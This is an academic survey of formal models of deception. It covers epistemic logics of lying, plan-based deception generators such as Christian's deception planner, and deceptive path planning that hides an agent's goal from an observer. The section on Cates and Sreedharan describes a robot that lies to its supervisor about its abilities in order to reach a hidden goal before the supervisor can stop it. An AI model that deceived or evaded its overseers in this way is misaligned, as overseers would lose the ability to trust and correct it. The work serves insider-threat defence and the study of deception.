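Van Ditmarsch defines three types of hearer, who differ in what they do when a statement contradicts something they already believe. He contrasts the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which one man discovers lying in a world where everyone believes everything, with a Grimm tale made up of lies that nobody could believe, such as a crab chasing a hare. In the film, the man tells a bank clerk that he has $800 in his account, and although her screen shows $300, she apologises for the error and pays him. Suppose the guard has seen the glass cutter and is sure that the thief is no repairer, so he considers only s possible, but she still tells him p.

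- A guard who accepts everything eliminates s and has no possible worlds left. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds he considers possible, so he believes p, ¬p and everything else.
- A guard who accepts only what is consistent with his beliefs ignores her and goes on believing ¬p.
- A guard who revises his beliefs gives up ¬p and comes to believe p consistently. To represent him, the model must include worlds that he does not currently consider possible and rank them by plausibility, so that he has somewhere to move to.

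A guard who believes everything also believes that the woman at the door is a thief, so he is a poor model of a deceived person in this situation. Fowler and colleagues think such hearers are hardly worth studying and work with the second type instead. The bank clerk in the film is closer to the third type because she sees the evidence and explains it away.

A guard of the second type may also learn something about the speaker. According to van Ditmarsch, a hearer who already believed the opposite has to decide whether the speaker is mistaken, bluffing or lying. In Heidenreich's example of this problem, an estate agent praises a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter and sees that the floor is poor. The estate agent has lied, but he has not deceived the customer about the floor under any definition of deception that requires success.

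A liar can't always tell in advance that a lie will fail. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with a puzzle in which Anne and Bill each receive a natural number, counting from 0, and know that the two numbers differ by one. Anne gets 2 and Bill gets 3, and each is told only their own number. Anne lies to Bill by saying, "I know your number." She could know it only if she had 0, because Bill would then have to have 1. Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne has 2 or 4, and he does not believe her. But Anne thought that Bill might have 1, in which case he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0. Van Ditmarsch therefore does not require that the hearer think the lie could be true, or that the liar believe the hearer thinks so.

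None of these hearers takes a statement as evidence for its opposite. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. Trofim disbelieves him and draws that conclusion, so Pavel has deceived him by telling the truth. A logic that covers this case needs a fourth type of hearer.

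### Lies, bluffs and true statements

Sakama's 2015 account distinguishes deception by lying, by bluffing and by telling the truth. In all three, the speaker's statement leads the target to believe something false, but they differ in whether the speaker believes the statement. The thief deceives by lying. The man who vouches for a bridge he knows nothing about deceives by bluffing if the bridge is dangerous. John deceives Mary by telling the truth when he mentions his permanent job and she concludes that his income will be stable. The target's false conclusion can therefore differ from the speaker's statement. Fowler and colleagues find this account closest to Carson's definition, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the conclusion is true.

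Deceiving someone by telling the truth is harder in these models than in real life, because a true and sincere statement can deceive only a target who already believes something false. A target who considers the actual world possible has no false beliefs, since whatever they believe is true in that world too. A true and sincere statement does not eliminate the actual world, so the target still has no false beliefs after hearing it. Mary, for example, must already wrongly believe that a permanent job at this company means a stable income.

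Real hearers also draw conclusions by default, which is one reason to describe deception as nonmonotonic. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will probably conclude that Tweety can fly, even without believing that all birds can. A speaker who knows that Tweety is a penguin can therefore deceive them by saying only that Tweety is a bird.

Fowler and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call strategic deception, in which the target must also do what the deceiver wants. In their example, a robot guards a laboratory and has orders to avoid conflict. A would-be thief asks for the key, and the robot tells him it has given the key to the building's secretary. If he believes this and still keeps asking, the robot has deceived him in Sakama's sense, but its strategic deception has failed.

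### Lies that come true

Some false statements become true when someone makes them. Suppose an accomplice tells the undecided guard, "Either she is a repairer or you believe she is." Both halves are false at first. The guard knows that he does not believe she is a repairer, so he reasons that the statement can be true only if she is one, and he comes to believe that she is. His new belief makes the second half true, and therefore the whole statement. Ågotnes and colleagues call such a statement a true lie. Formally, φ is a true lie if ¬φ → [φ]φ always holds, which means that whenever φ is false, it is true after someone announces it.

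The accomplice has still deceived the guard, who falsely believes p. A definition based only on whether the statement is true after the announcement would not count this as deception. A definition that separates the statement from the conclusion, as Sakama's does, correctly counts it.

In a slower example from the number puzzle, Anne first says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number, which shows him that she does not have 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne has 2, so she thinks he has either 1 or 3, and he could know her number only if he had 1. She concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. If she had 4, she would have seen that Bill was lying and would not have said this. Bill can therefore infer from her reply that she has 2. He now knows her number, as he had falsely claimed, while Anne still wrongly believes that he has 1.

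Some true lies hardly count as deception. If the accomplice says only "You believe she is a repairer", the guard knows this is false. A guard who accepts everything will then believe every sentence, including "She is a repairer", which makes the accomplice's statement true. Ågotnes and colleagues don't find this form of lying very interesting.

A statement can also come true because people act on it. In another example from Ågotnes and colleagues, two friends are unsure whether to go to a party. Someone lies to each that the other is going, so both go. If "she is going" describes what the friend has decided so far, each had a false belief for a while. If it is a prediction, neither belief was false, and the liar made an accurate prediction without believing it.

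### Beliefs already held and beliefs passed on

Suppose the museum's manager has mistakenly told the guard that the woman at the side door is a repairer. The guard already believes this claim, p, when the thief tells him the same thing, so her lie doesn't change his set of possible worlds. The formula [lie p] B_b p is still true. Requiring that he did not believe p beforehand would exclude this case, but it would also exclude cases where the thief's lie stops the guard from checking a belief he already holds.

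Chisholm and Feehan's test is whether the target would have lost the false belief "but for the act". She deceived the guard if he was about to ask for a work order and her story reassured him, but not if he would have waved her through anyway. The announcement model can't apply this test because it represents the guard before and after her story, but not what he would have done had she said nothing. Sakama and Caminada's formula F_a B_b p is meant for beliefs that continue, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether her story kept him from losing the belief. Causal games explicitly compare what happens with and without the act.

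The test can miss deception when two people mislead the same target. Suppose the thief and an accomplice both reassure a doubtful guard, and either of them would have been enough. The guard would have kept his false belief without the thief's story, and also without the accomplice's, so when the test is applied to each person separately, neither counts as having deceived him.

In indirect deception, someone who believes a lie passes it on honestly. The guard radios a colleague upstairs that a repairer is on her way, and the colleague believes him. In van Ditmarsch's logic, the thief's successful lie produces B_b p, the condition for the guard to announce p truthfully, so a single lie can pass through any number of honest speakers.

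On the traditional definition, the guard did not deceive the colleague, because he believed what he said. Chisholm and Feehan allow unintentional deception, so on their account he did. The thief could have deceived the colleague without speaking to him, because deception, unlike lying, does not require the target to be the person addressed. On the traditional definition, though, she must have intended him to form the belief, for example by counting on the guard to use his radio. The announcement model is the same whether or not she intended this, since it includes neither her intention nor a record of who said what to whom. Similarly, if the estate agent had planted the story with the friend his customer relied on, he would be partly responsible for her false belief, even though she would have heard the same words.

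### Hiding and showing

The logics described so far deal with messages, so they handle the thief's story better than the cloth over her glass cutter. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) extends dynamic epistemic logic to what people see. It distinguishes dissimulation, which hides something true (covering the glass cutter), from simulation, which shows something false (wearing a repair firm's overalls).

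Their main example is the French Drop, a trick in which a magician pretends to take a coin from her left hand with her right but keeps it hidden in her left palm. The audience then believes that the coin is in her right hand and, in the logic's terms, also observes it there.

In this logic, an agent can observe something without believing it, and failing to observe p is different from observing ¬p. The logic has no separate operator for attention, but Icard and Fervari distinguish merely having something in view from recognising it, and they treat showing as directing the audience's attention and so producing beliefs.

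Icard and Fervari distinguish hiding from withholding, a distinction that the formulas of Sakama and Caminada don't make. Successful dissimulation may do no more than leave the audience without a true belief, so Icard and Fervari count as misdirection some cases that critics of negative deception would call keeping someone in the dark.

Separating observation from belief also matters for the guard. In the earlier museum model, if he saw the glass cutter, he always believed it was there and concluded that the woman was not a repairer. But a guard who looks into the open bag while thinking about something else may see the cutter without forming any belief about it.

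## Planning lies so that the target serves a hidden goal

The logics of lying and deception describe what the guard believes after the thief tells him that she is a repairer, but not why she chose that story. A plan can show why, because each step is included to make a later step possible, and a lie can be one of the steps.

### Working backwards from the goal

A planner can work backward from its goal. It looks for an action that would achieve the goal, then for actions that would make that action possible, and continues until every remaining condition is already true. Taylor's *Intent to Deceive* (1984) used this kind of reasoning to construct deceptions.

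In Taylor's example, John and his sister Mary want to watch different programmes on the same television. John can watch his programme if Mary does not watch hers. She has to be near the set to watch it, so he needs her to leave. She will leave if she believes there is something more exciting elsewhere, so he mentions that he has seen several girls going to the theatre to see Robert Redford, and she leaves.

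Each step makes the lie less closely related to the television. Taylor argues that this hides John's intention, since Mary is unlikely to connect Redford with the television and comes to see her brother as a benefactor. John could also have told her that the set was broken, but she could have checked that by switching it on.

Taylor lists eight ways to choose what the target should believe or pursue, and five ways to make the lie convincing, such as flattering the target or claiming that other people believe it too. That gives forty combinations for any situation, but usually only a few are acceptable. Taylor was still writing the program that would generate these combinations.

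### What the deception planner needs to know

*Strategic Deception in Agents* describes the deception planner, a working program of this kind that Christian built for his 2004 master's thesis under R. Michael Young. In the opening example, a serial killer meets Danielle as she walks to a petrol station to phone for help with her car. He tells her that the phone there is out of order and offers her the one in his house instead.

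In the formal version, the killer says truthfully that there is a phone in his house, and falsely that it works and that the one at the petrol station does not. Danielle's own goal is to get her car towed, and she now has a plan for doing so that takes her into his house.

Christian calls her presence in the house the ulterior goal. It is only a step towards the killer's top-level goal, which is to murder her out of sight, and the planner has no representation of that. The planner needs these inputs:

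- the ulterior goals and the actual state of the world
- the target's own goals and the actions it can perform
- the facts that the target knows (K) and will not accept lies about, and the facts that it merely believes (B) and would give up if told otherwise
- the target's way of comparing plans, which in the thesis is always to prefer the one with the fewest steps
- observation rules, which specify what the target sees and when

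Everything in K and B is true at the start, so the target's false beliefs all come from the deceiver. The output is a set of facts for the deceiver to assert (F) and a set for it to deny (NF). The target then makes its own plan on the basis of

(K ∪ B ∪ F) − NF

which is everything it knew or believed, plus what the deceiver asserted, minus what the deceiver denied. It carries out this plan one step at a time. It stops if it sees that something the deceiver said is false, or if it finds that it can't perform the next action.

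The deceiver therefore needs a plan that appears to achieve the target's goals and actually achieves the ulterior goals along the way. Christian calls this the candidate plan. Every action in it must help the target towards its own goals, because the target has no reason to do anything else. The ulterior goals must all be true at the same moment, and the target must not discover any lie before then, though it may afterwards. Once Danielle is inside, she can find out that the killer's phone is dead, but a lie she could detect from the doorstep would be useless to him.

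### Searching for the plan

Christian adapted a planner called LPG, which starts with an empty plan and repeatedly picks a condition that the plan does not yet meet. For each action that would meet this condition, LPG estimates how much more work the action would leave, and it usually chooses the one that would leave the least. Christian added two terms to this estimate, one for the remaining distance to the ulterior goals and one for the work of keeping lies hidden.

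Suppose the target could reach its own goal by three routes. One has five actions, the third of which achieves the ulterior goal. Another has ten, the last of which achieves it. The remaining route is a single action that doesn't achieve it. The planner works backwards, so it compares the last actions of the routes, and lower scores are better. The five-action route scores 8, which is 5 for its length plus 3 for the distance from its end back to the ulterior goal. The ten-action route scores 10 + 1 = 11. The single action has an infinite score because no chain of actions connects it to the ulterior goal, so the planner discards it. The target would much prefer the single action, though, so the deceiver also has to make it seem impossible.

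A lie can meet a condition that no action could meet. The planner uses the observation rules to work out when the target would see that a lie was false, and it adds a cost for the steps needed to prevent this until the ulterior goals are true. The method can change during the plan. If the lie is about what is in a box, the plan might keep the target out of the room at first and have the box closed later.

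### Five rooms and a key

Christian works through an example set in a small building. The start room leads to room A, which leads to room B and to a dead end that is in effect a trap (the program calls it "ug-room"). Room B leads to the goal room. The target is in the start room and wants to be in the goal room with a key. The deceiver wants the target to be in the trap room with the key.

The target correctly believes that these doors exist, but it would accept new information about them. It does not know that the key is in room A. It always knows where it is and what it is carrying, and it sees everything in its current room, including the doors.

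The planner builds the candidate plan in five rounds. The costs are from the program's printed output, and lower is better.

| Condition to meet | Planner's choice | Cost | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the goal room | Enter it from the trap room | 7.50 | Entering from any other room costs 9.62, because it does not bring the target closer to the trap |
| Be in the trap room | Enter it from room A | 3.20 | Entering from elsewhere costs 8.80 to 12.00 and relies on a door that does not exist |
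| Be in room A | Enter it from the start room | 6.67 | All others cost millions |
| A door from the trap room to the goal room | Lie that there is one | 2.50 | No action can create a door |
| Have the key | Take it in room A before moving on | 1.25 | Taking it elsewhere or later has an effectively infinite cost |

In the resulting plan, the target goes to room A, takes the key, and goes through the trap room to the goal room. The last step is impossible because the door to the goal room is missing, but the target can't see this until it is in the trap room with the key, as the deceiver wants.

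The planner must still make sure the target would choose this plan. It runs an ordinary planner on what the target would believe after hearing the lie and finds a competing plan, in which the target takes the key and goes through room B to the goal room. That plan also has four steps, so the target might choose either.

To block a competing plan, the deceiver denies a fact the plan depends on. It can't deny that there is a door between rooms A and B, because the target would see that door on entering room A. In Christian's model, a target that catches any lie, even an irrelevant one, stops trusting everything else the deceiver said. It is safer to deny the door between room B and the goal room, because the target can see it only from those two rooms, and the candidate plan takes the target to the trap room before it reaches either of them.

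After adding this second lie, the planner finds no further competing plan before it reaches its search limit. This doesn't prove that none exists, but in this building that is easy to check, because the target now believes that the only way into the goal room is through the trap room.

The deceiver tells the target three things that it did not already believe:

- The key is in room A (true).
- The trap room leads to the goal room (false).
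- Room B does not lead to the goal room (false).

The plan needs the true statement as much as the lies, because the target can't plan to fetch the key without knowing where it is. The true statement is also the first one the target can check, since it sees the key on entering room A, before it has had to rely on either lie. Beyond these statements, the planner has the deceiver say as little as possible, because any extra fact might allow another competing plan.

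The example also shows how little the target reasons about what it hears. The program denies only that room B leads to the goal room, so the target still believes that the goal room leads to room B. A target that knew doors work in both directions would notice the contradiction. Christian proposes adding rules of deduction to the target for such cases.

The planner also can't give the target a new goal, as John did with his sister Mary, because it treats the target's goals as fixed. Christian suggests extending the model so that new beliefs can give the target new goals, which the deceiver could then trigger on purpose.

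### Getting help and choosing evidence

The earlier *Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) studied agents that use deception to obtain help. GOLEM is a simulated world in which agents build things out of blocks. As Christian describes it, an agent called Eve may want one large tower while another, Adam, wants two small ones. Eve can tell Adam the truth or lie about what she can do, and whether he helps depends on his attitude towards her. An agent's character affects when it lies. A lazy agent may claim that it can't do work it could do, while a pragmatic one lies only when it has to.

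*The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999), a report on the workshop where the GOLEM work appeared, lists other forms of deception that GOLEM allows. Agents see different parts of the world, so they can lie about the parts that others can't see. They can also deceive by their behaviour without saying anything, or leave another agent's mistake uncorrected. They can deceive by accident, because they don't know all the effects of their actions. Agents deceive because their goals conflict with those of other agents, never for the sake of deceiving.

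Christian's main criticism is that GOLEM does not use a model of the target's goals and beliefs to shape its lies. But Falcone and Firozabadi report that a deceiver in GOLEM must have an image of the other agent's mind and be able to reason about its abilities, personality, goals and plans. Both accounts could be right if a deceiver uses this image to judge whether the other agent will help, but not to work out which false facts would redirect that agent's plan.

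*Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003) presents Mouth of Truth, a system for making someone believe a chosen falsehood. It represents the target's mind as a belief network, which records how likely the target thinks each fact is and how strongly one fact supports another. For example, someone convinced that it has just rained will probably also believe that the ground is wet.

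In an invented example, a target thinks there is a 30% chance that it has rained. It thinks the ground is 90% likely to be wet if it has rained and 20% likely if it has not, so it gives wet ground a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A deceiver who persuades the target that it has rained raises this probability to 0.9 without mentioning the ground.

According to Christian, Mouth of Truth picks statements by how well they undermine the target's relevant beliefs, make it doubt itself or lead it to infer something false. It also favours statements that leave the deceiver a way out. A claim to be uncertain is very hard to disprove, and a deceiver whose claim turns out to be false can blame an unreliable source. Christian suggests using Mouth of Truth with the deception planner, which would work out what the target has to believe, while Mouth of Truth would find a way to convince it.

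### Rules for strategic deception

Fowler and colleagues write their account of strategic deception as inference rules that a program can apply one at a time. They use the cognitive event calculus, a logic in which B(a, t, φ) means agent a believes φ at time t. This logic does not use possible worlds, so its agents do not automatically believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

In their example, a robot guarding a laboratory tells a would-be thief that it has given the key to the secretary, so he concludes that the robot no longer has the key. If he hesitates, the robot can support its claim by adding, for example, that the secretary needed the key to let students in.

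The rules derive the thief's departure from the robot's intention to deceive him. A robot that intends to deceive the thief, and believes he would give up if he thought it had no key, may state something false that justifies thinking it has no key. The thief accepts any statement consistent with what he already believes. If a belief gives him a reason to act, he forms an intention and acts on it. Fowler and colleagues set out the proof in twelve steps, including its assumptions, and also ran it in an automated reasoner.

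Fowler and colleagues reject a proposed lie if it contradicts the target's beliefs, or if believing it would not lead the target to do what the deceiver wants. In their proof, the story about the secretary and the claim that the thief will give up if he believes the robot has no key are both assumptions. They leave the generation of lies to future work. Christian's planner has to meet similar requirements, but it also generates the lies.

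Their definition also requires the deceiver to cause the false belief, while their rule for success requires only that the robot carries out its deception and the thief does what the robot wanted. By this rule, the robot would have deceived a thief who believed nothing it said about the secretary and left because his phone rang.

### Lying to a supervisor

In Christian's examples the deceiver talks and the target acts. Cates and Sreedharan (2026) reverse these roles in *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, presented at the fortieth conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their deceiver is a trusted member of an organisation who has a secret goal, and the target is a supervisor who watches and can step in. They intend the work to help organisations prepare for such insiders.

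In one example, a supervisor sends a robot to a square on a grid and expects it to take the shortest path, which is two diagonal moves to the northeast. The robot secretly wants to reach a different square. It tells the supervisor that it can't move northeast, perhaps claiming that its wheels are stuck. The shortest path without diagonal moves passes close to the square the robot wants. The robot follows this path but continues straight where the supervisor expects it to turn north.

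A plan of this kind has to meet three conditions:

- It reaches the hidden goal.
- Its opening part is also the beginning of a best plan for the assigned goal, given what the supervisor believes after hearing the lies.
- The part that remains takes no more than κ steps, where κ is the minimum number of steps that the supervisor needs to stop the robot.

The number κ, like the trap room, sets a deadline after which discovery no longer helps the target. The robot's lie resembles Eve's in GOLEM because both misstate what an agent can do, but the robot lies to explain a detour rather than to get help. Other planners hide a goal through their choice of movements, without making false statements.

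Cates and Sreedharan's program looks for the plan that needs the fewest lies, much as the first maxim of Sakama and colleagues recommends. Each change to the supervisor's picture of the task counts as one lie, and all lies count equally. Cates and Sreedharan note that a more realistic version would count less believable lies more heavily.

In Cates and Sreedharan's grid experiments, the average number of lies rose with the distance between the hidden goal and the path the supervisor expected, from 0.17 at a distance of one to 1 at a distance of four. Many hidden goals needed no lie because the expected path already passed close enough. The researchers report a correlation of 0.999 between distance and number of lies, which is the correlation across the four averages. Individual runs varied a great deal, and at a distance of four the standard deviation (1.41) was larger than the average. Still,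 an organisation could make an insider's task harder by keeping routine work well away from anything sensitive.

They also tested a lie on 42 people who played the supervisor. Participants were told that the robot should take the shortest path and that they should stop it if it did anything unexpected. When the robot took a longer path without explaining why, 16 of 21 participants stopped it before it reached its hidden goal, compared with 1 of 21 when it lied about the reason.

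### If the deceiver misjudges the target

Christian's planner and the one by Cates and Sreedharan both start with a complete model of the target. In the five-room example, a single mistake in this model could spoil the plan. If the target had walked from room B to the goal room the day before, it would know that the door existed and reject the lie about it. It would still have a four-step plan that avoids the trap, and it would probably distrust whatever else the deceiver had said.

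Christian's program also assumes that the target compares plans by counting steps, but he remarks that Danielle might prefer any plan that does not rely on a stranger. She might then choose a long walk to another phone over a short walk to the killer's house, and a planner that counted only steps would not try to block the longer walk.

The deception planner can fail even with a correct model. Christian assumes that the target always finds a shortest plan, but the deception planner gives up that guarantee to run faster, so the target may find a shorter plan that the deceiver missed. Christian accepts this because a human deceiver could make the same mistake. He reports that the planner succeeds in "a significant number of cases" but gives no success rate. He proposes randomised tests and comparisons with human liars as future work.

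In this model, a target that knows more is harder to deceive, because the deceiver may have to block more competing plans and has fewer facts to lie about. If the target knows enough, no set of lies will work.

Cates and Sreedharan assume that the supervisor and the robot understand the task in the same way except for the robot's goal, and that neither is uncertain about what the other believes. Their experiment does not test this assumption, because the instructions led participants to expect what the robot's lie was designed to match. A real insider would have to find out what a supervisor expects. Cates and Sreedharan suggest learning this through conversation, although the questions might attract attention.

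### If the target has doubts

Christian also assumes that some other process has already determined which lies the target would believe. Cates and Sreedharan assume that the supervisor believes every lie, because insiders start out trusted. Their experiment supports this for a simple case, since 20 of the 21 people who heard the lie let the robot carry on. But those people were watching a robot on a small grid, and the task gave them no particular reason to suspect that the robot had its own goal.

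Firozabadi and Jones, whose argument Falcone and Firozabadi summarise, hold that a deceiver can succeed only if the target trusts it about the message in question. They build this into their formula for a deceitful action:

¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b E_a m ∧ B_a (E_a m ⇒_b p)

Agent a does not believe p, but it makes b believe that a has sent the message m. Agent a also believes that b treats the sending of m as sufficient evidence for p. The arrow representing this evidence relation has the subscript b because the same message might not convince anyone else. If a is wrong about how b treats its messages, the attempt fails.

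Trust can also depend on what the target thinks the speaker wants. *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, by da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, presents a framework in which whether a hearer accepts a message depends partly on the hearer's own goals and on the hearer's beliefs about the source's goals. Hiding a top-level goal therefore also helps make the lies believable. If Danielle suspected why the man wanted her in his house, she would have reason to doubt what he said about the petrol station's phone.

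The deception planner can't represent this suspicion, because its target has no beliefs about the deceiver. The target detects a lie only by encountering a fact that contradicts it. Some recent work gives targets better defences. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how AI can help negotiators detect offers that are too good to be true. John's story about Redford was roughly such an offer. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues use anomaly detection to limit the harm a deceiver can do.

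Christian recognises that a target able to detect lies would need a model of the deceiver. A planner facing such a target would have to allow for uncertain trust and for what the target could infer about the speaker from each statement. For example, Danielle might believe that the petrol station's phone is broken and still wonder why a stranger is so keen for her to use his.

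## Hiding a goal from an observer who watches actions

Computer scientists use the term "goal recognition" for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Danielle does this if she wonders why a stranger is so keen for her to use his phone. An observer can also do it with an agent that never speaks, such as a lorry on a road or a visitor walking through a museum. An agent that knows how the observer infers goals can choose actions that mislead the observer, without stating anything.

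### Inferring a goal from movements

Goal recognition programs usually assume that the agent they watch is fairly efficient. If a visitor walks away from the café, she is probably not going to the café. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, measure this by comparing two costs for each possible goal g, the cheapest way to reach g from the agent's current location n and the cheapest way to reach it from the start s:

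costdif(g) = cost(n, g) − cost(s, g)

The lower this number, the more progress the agent has made towards g, and the more probable g is. A common formula, which Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, also use, turns the cost differences into probabilities:

P(g | n) = P(g) e^(−costdif(g)) / Σ P(h) e^(−costdif(h))

Here P(g) is the probability the observer gave to g before seeing any actions, and the sum runs over every possible goal h. The formula depends only on the agent's starting and current locations, not on the route it took between them.

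Suppose the museum thief enters by the side door and moves one square at a time north, south, east or west. The painting is five squares east and three north of the door, eight steps away. The alarm's control box is one square east and five north of the door, six steps from both the door and the painting. The guard watches her on a camera and at first thinks she is equally likely to be heading for the painting or the control box.

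If she takes two steps east, her distance to the painting falls from 8 to 6, while her distance to the box stays at 6. The cost differences are −2 for the painting and 0 for the box, so the guard's probability for the painting rises from 0.5 to e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable to the observer than any other goal, and deceptive if it does not. Every deceptive step hides the real goal, because at least one other goal is at least as probable. The step also points to a false goal if that goal is strictly more probable than the real one. The last deceptive point is the location after which every step is truthful.

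The thief has many routes to the painting. Three of them show the difference.

| Route | Steps | Guard's probability for the painting | Distance to the painting at the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| East-first: five east, three north | 8 | 0.50 after step 1, 0.88 after step 2, then higher | 7 |
| Ambiguous: one east, three north, four east | 8 | 0.50 up to step 4, 0.88 after step 5, then higher | 4 |
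| Decoy: one east, five north to the box, four east, two south | 12 | 0.50 up to step 4, 0.02 at the box, 0.50 after step 8, 0.88 after step 9, then higher | 4 |

The ambiguous route adds no steps, because its first four steps lie on shortest paths to both places. The decoy route adds four steps and deceives the guard for longer, but she gets no closer to the painting before he works out where she is going.

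No route can do better than 4. On a shortest path between the painting and the box, the guard's opinion tips where the two cost differences are equal. If that point is β steps from the painting, it is 6 − β steps from the box, so β − 8 = (6 − β) − 6, which gives β = 4. In general,

β = [cost(real, false) + cost(start, real) − cost(start, false)] / 2

With several false goals, the agent calculates β for each and takes the smallest. Every location closer to the real goal than this smallest β is truthful, whichever path the agent took to reach it.

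Masters and Sardina tested their strategies on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three added false goals. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9, and 12% of them were still deceptive just before the radius where deception becomes impossible. Going to a false goal first kept every path deceptive up to the radius but raised the average length to 375.2. A search that discarded every truthful location before the radius also kept every path deceptive, with an average length of 248.7, about 15% longer than the shortest path. This search was hundreds of times slower than the other strategies, but it spent most of that time calculating probabilities that a planner could calculate in advance for a known map.

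These results depend on the observer using the formula. On the decoy route, the thief reaches the box at step 6 and walks away from it at step 7, yet the formula still gives the box a probability of 0.88. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that a human observer would rule out a false goal as soon as the agent left it.

### Deceptive policies by linear programming

Movements do not always have predictable results. For example, a driver may choose a road without knowing how long the trip will take in traffic. In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) therefore compute a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

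Their observer has prior beliefs about the goals, a cost for each action, and a parameter α for how much inefficiency it expects. It predicts goals with

P(G | s) ∝ P(G) e^(V_G(s) − V_G(s₁))

where s₁ is the starting state, s is the current state, ∝ means "proportional to", and V_G(s) measures how good s is for an agent heading to G. If the observer expects perfect efficiency, V_G(s) is simply minus the cheapest cost of reaching G, and the formula becomes the museum guard's. As α grows, detours surprise the observer less and tell it less. An observer who expects completely random movement learns nothing from watching, so nothing the agent does can mislead it, and the agent's best policy is to take the shortest path.

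The agent pays a penalty in each state, which depends on the kind of deception it wants. With G* as the true goal, the penalties are

- exaggeration: 1 + P(G*) − (the highest probability of any other goal)
- ambiguity: the sum of |P(G) − P(H)| over all ordered pairs of goals G and H

In the museum, they work out as follows.

| Guard's probability for the painting | Exaggeration penalty | Ambiguity penalty |
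|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.52 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.52 |

An agent that minimises the ambiguity penalty has as much reason to avoid making the guard confident about the wrong goal as about the right one.

To find the best policy, Savas and colleagues use a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program minimises

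Σ g(s, a) x(s, a)

where g is the penalty, optionally discounted in states further from the start to encourage longer detours. One set of constraints balances the flow. For every state that is not a goal, the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals is 1 if it is the starting state and 0 otherwise. Another constraint requires the agent to reach G* with the highest probability possible. Because everything is linear, standard software finds the best policy overall, and not just one that small changes cannot improve. The probability of taking action a in state s is then x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b.

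The solution may waste time, because the ambiguity objective doesn't penalize the thief for pacing back and forth among the squares where the guard is undecided before going on to the painting. Savas and colleagues therefore solve a second linear program to find, among the policies with the minimum penalty, the one with the fewest expected steps.

They also applied the method to the streets of Manhattan, using real data on traffic speeds. When the agent had to arrive within 40 minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, it headed for a false destination first. When the limit was 30 minutes, it drove straight to the real one.

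### Tests on people

Savas and colleagues showed 320 people part of a path across a nine-by-nine grid and asked which of two goals the agent was heading for and how confident they were. The study used four methods of generating paths and showed 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the path, with 20 people for each combination of method and length. Paths from the linear program led to wrong answers ten times as often as shortest paths, and twice as often as paths from an earlier method that improves a path by small adjustments. Masters and Sardina's simple strategy of visiting a false goal first also did better than shortest paths and the earlier method. Savas and colleagues may have printed this study's test statistics in the wrong place, because the statistics fit the design of their second study, which had 240 people and three methods.

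The second study used four goals. The false goal nearest the real one lay on the way to it, so the strategy of visiting that false goal first produced an ordinary shortest path. The linear program misled people significantly more than this strategy did. It did not differ significantly from the small-adjustments method in how often people's first guess was wrong, but it did better than that method when the researchers also asked for a second guess and counted people as deceived only if both were wrong.

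All the deceptive paths in these studies exaggerated a false goal, so the studies provide no evidence about whether ambiguous paths confuse people. Participants also had to judge from only part of one path and could not learn from earlier encounters with the agent.

### Plans without a map

Agents also reveal goals by stacking blocks or loading parcels onto aeroplanes. Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, hide goals in any task that an ordinary planner can solve. Their agent first heads for some intermediate state and then for its real goal. They choose this state in three ways:

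- Landmarks are facts that must become true in every plan for a goal, such as having the key to a locked room. An agent that achieves the landmarks of a false goal appears to want that goal.
- A centroid is a state from which the average cost of reaching the possible goals is lowest.
- A minimum covering state is one from which the most expensive goal to reach is as cheap as possible.

The planner can draw the observer's attention towards the false goals by leaving the real goal out when it calculates a centroid or covering state.

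Price and colleagues tested twelve such methods, and the strategy of achieving a false goal first, against two goal recognition programs. They used ten problems each from grids with locked cells, block stacking and parcel delivery. In parcel delivery, the lowest average plan cost was 13.7, and the programs failed to rank the real goal first during 40% to 44% of the plan. Achieving a false goal first raised the cost to 21.3 and the failure rate to about 90%. One of the covering-state methods had a cost of 16 and failure rates of 54% and 69%.

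They also propose a score for how efficiently a plan deceives. An action is truthful if it could begin a lowest-cost plan for the real goal from the current state, and deceptive otherwise. The score is the share of a plan's actions that are deceptive, divided by the share of its cost that is due to deception. The thief's ambiguous route contains no deceptive actions. Her decoy route contains two, the steps north towards the box that take her away from the painting, so its score is (2/12) / (4/12) = 0.5.

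On a grid where the agent only moves and every move counts as one, any detour scores 0.5, because each step away from the goal adds two steps to the route, the step itself and another to undo it. That probably explains why three methods tied for the best average score on grids, at 0.5. The score is more informative in parcel delivery, where detours vary in how much they add to the plan.

### Whether ambiguity is deception

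Price and colleagues define deceptive actions this way because they don't count ambiguity as deception. An observer who thinks the real goal is one of several is right. The traditional definition of deception supports them, since a guard who gives the painting and the box equal probability has no false belief about where the thief is going. He only lacks a true one, which Chisholm and Feehan called negative deception.

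Masters and Sardina's broader definition has some odd results. If all goals start out equally probable, every path begins with a deceptive step, before the agent has done anything. And if an observer gives the real goal a probability of 0.30 and another goal 0.31, the agent counts as "showing the false", although the observer would hardly claim to believe that either is the real goal.

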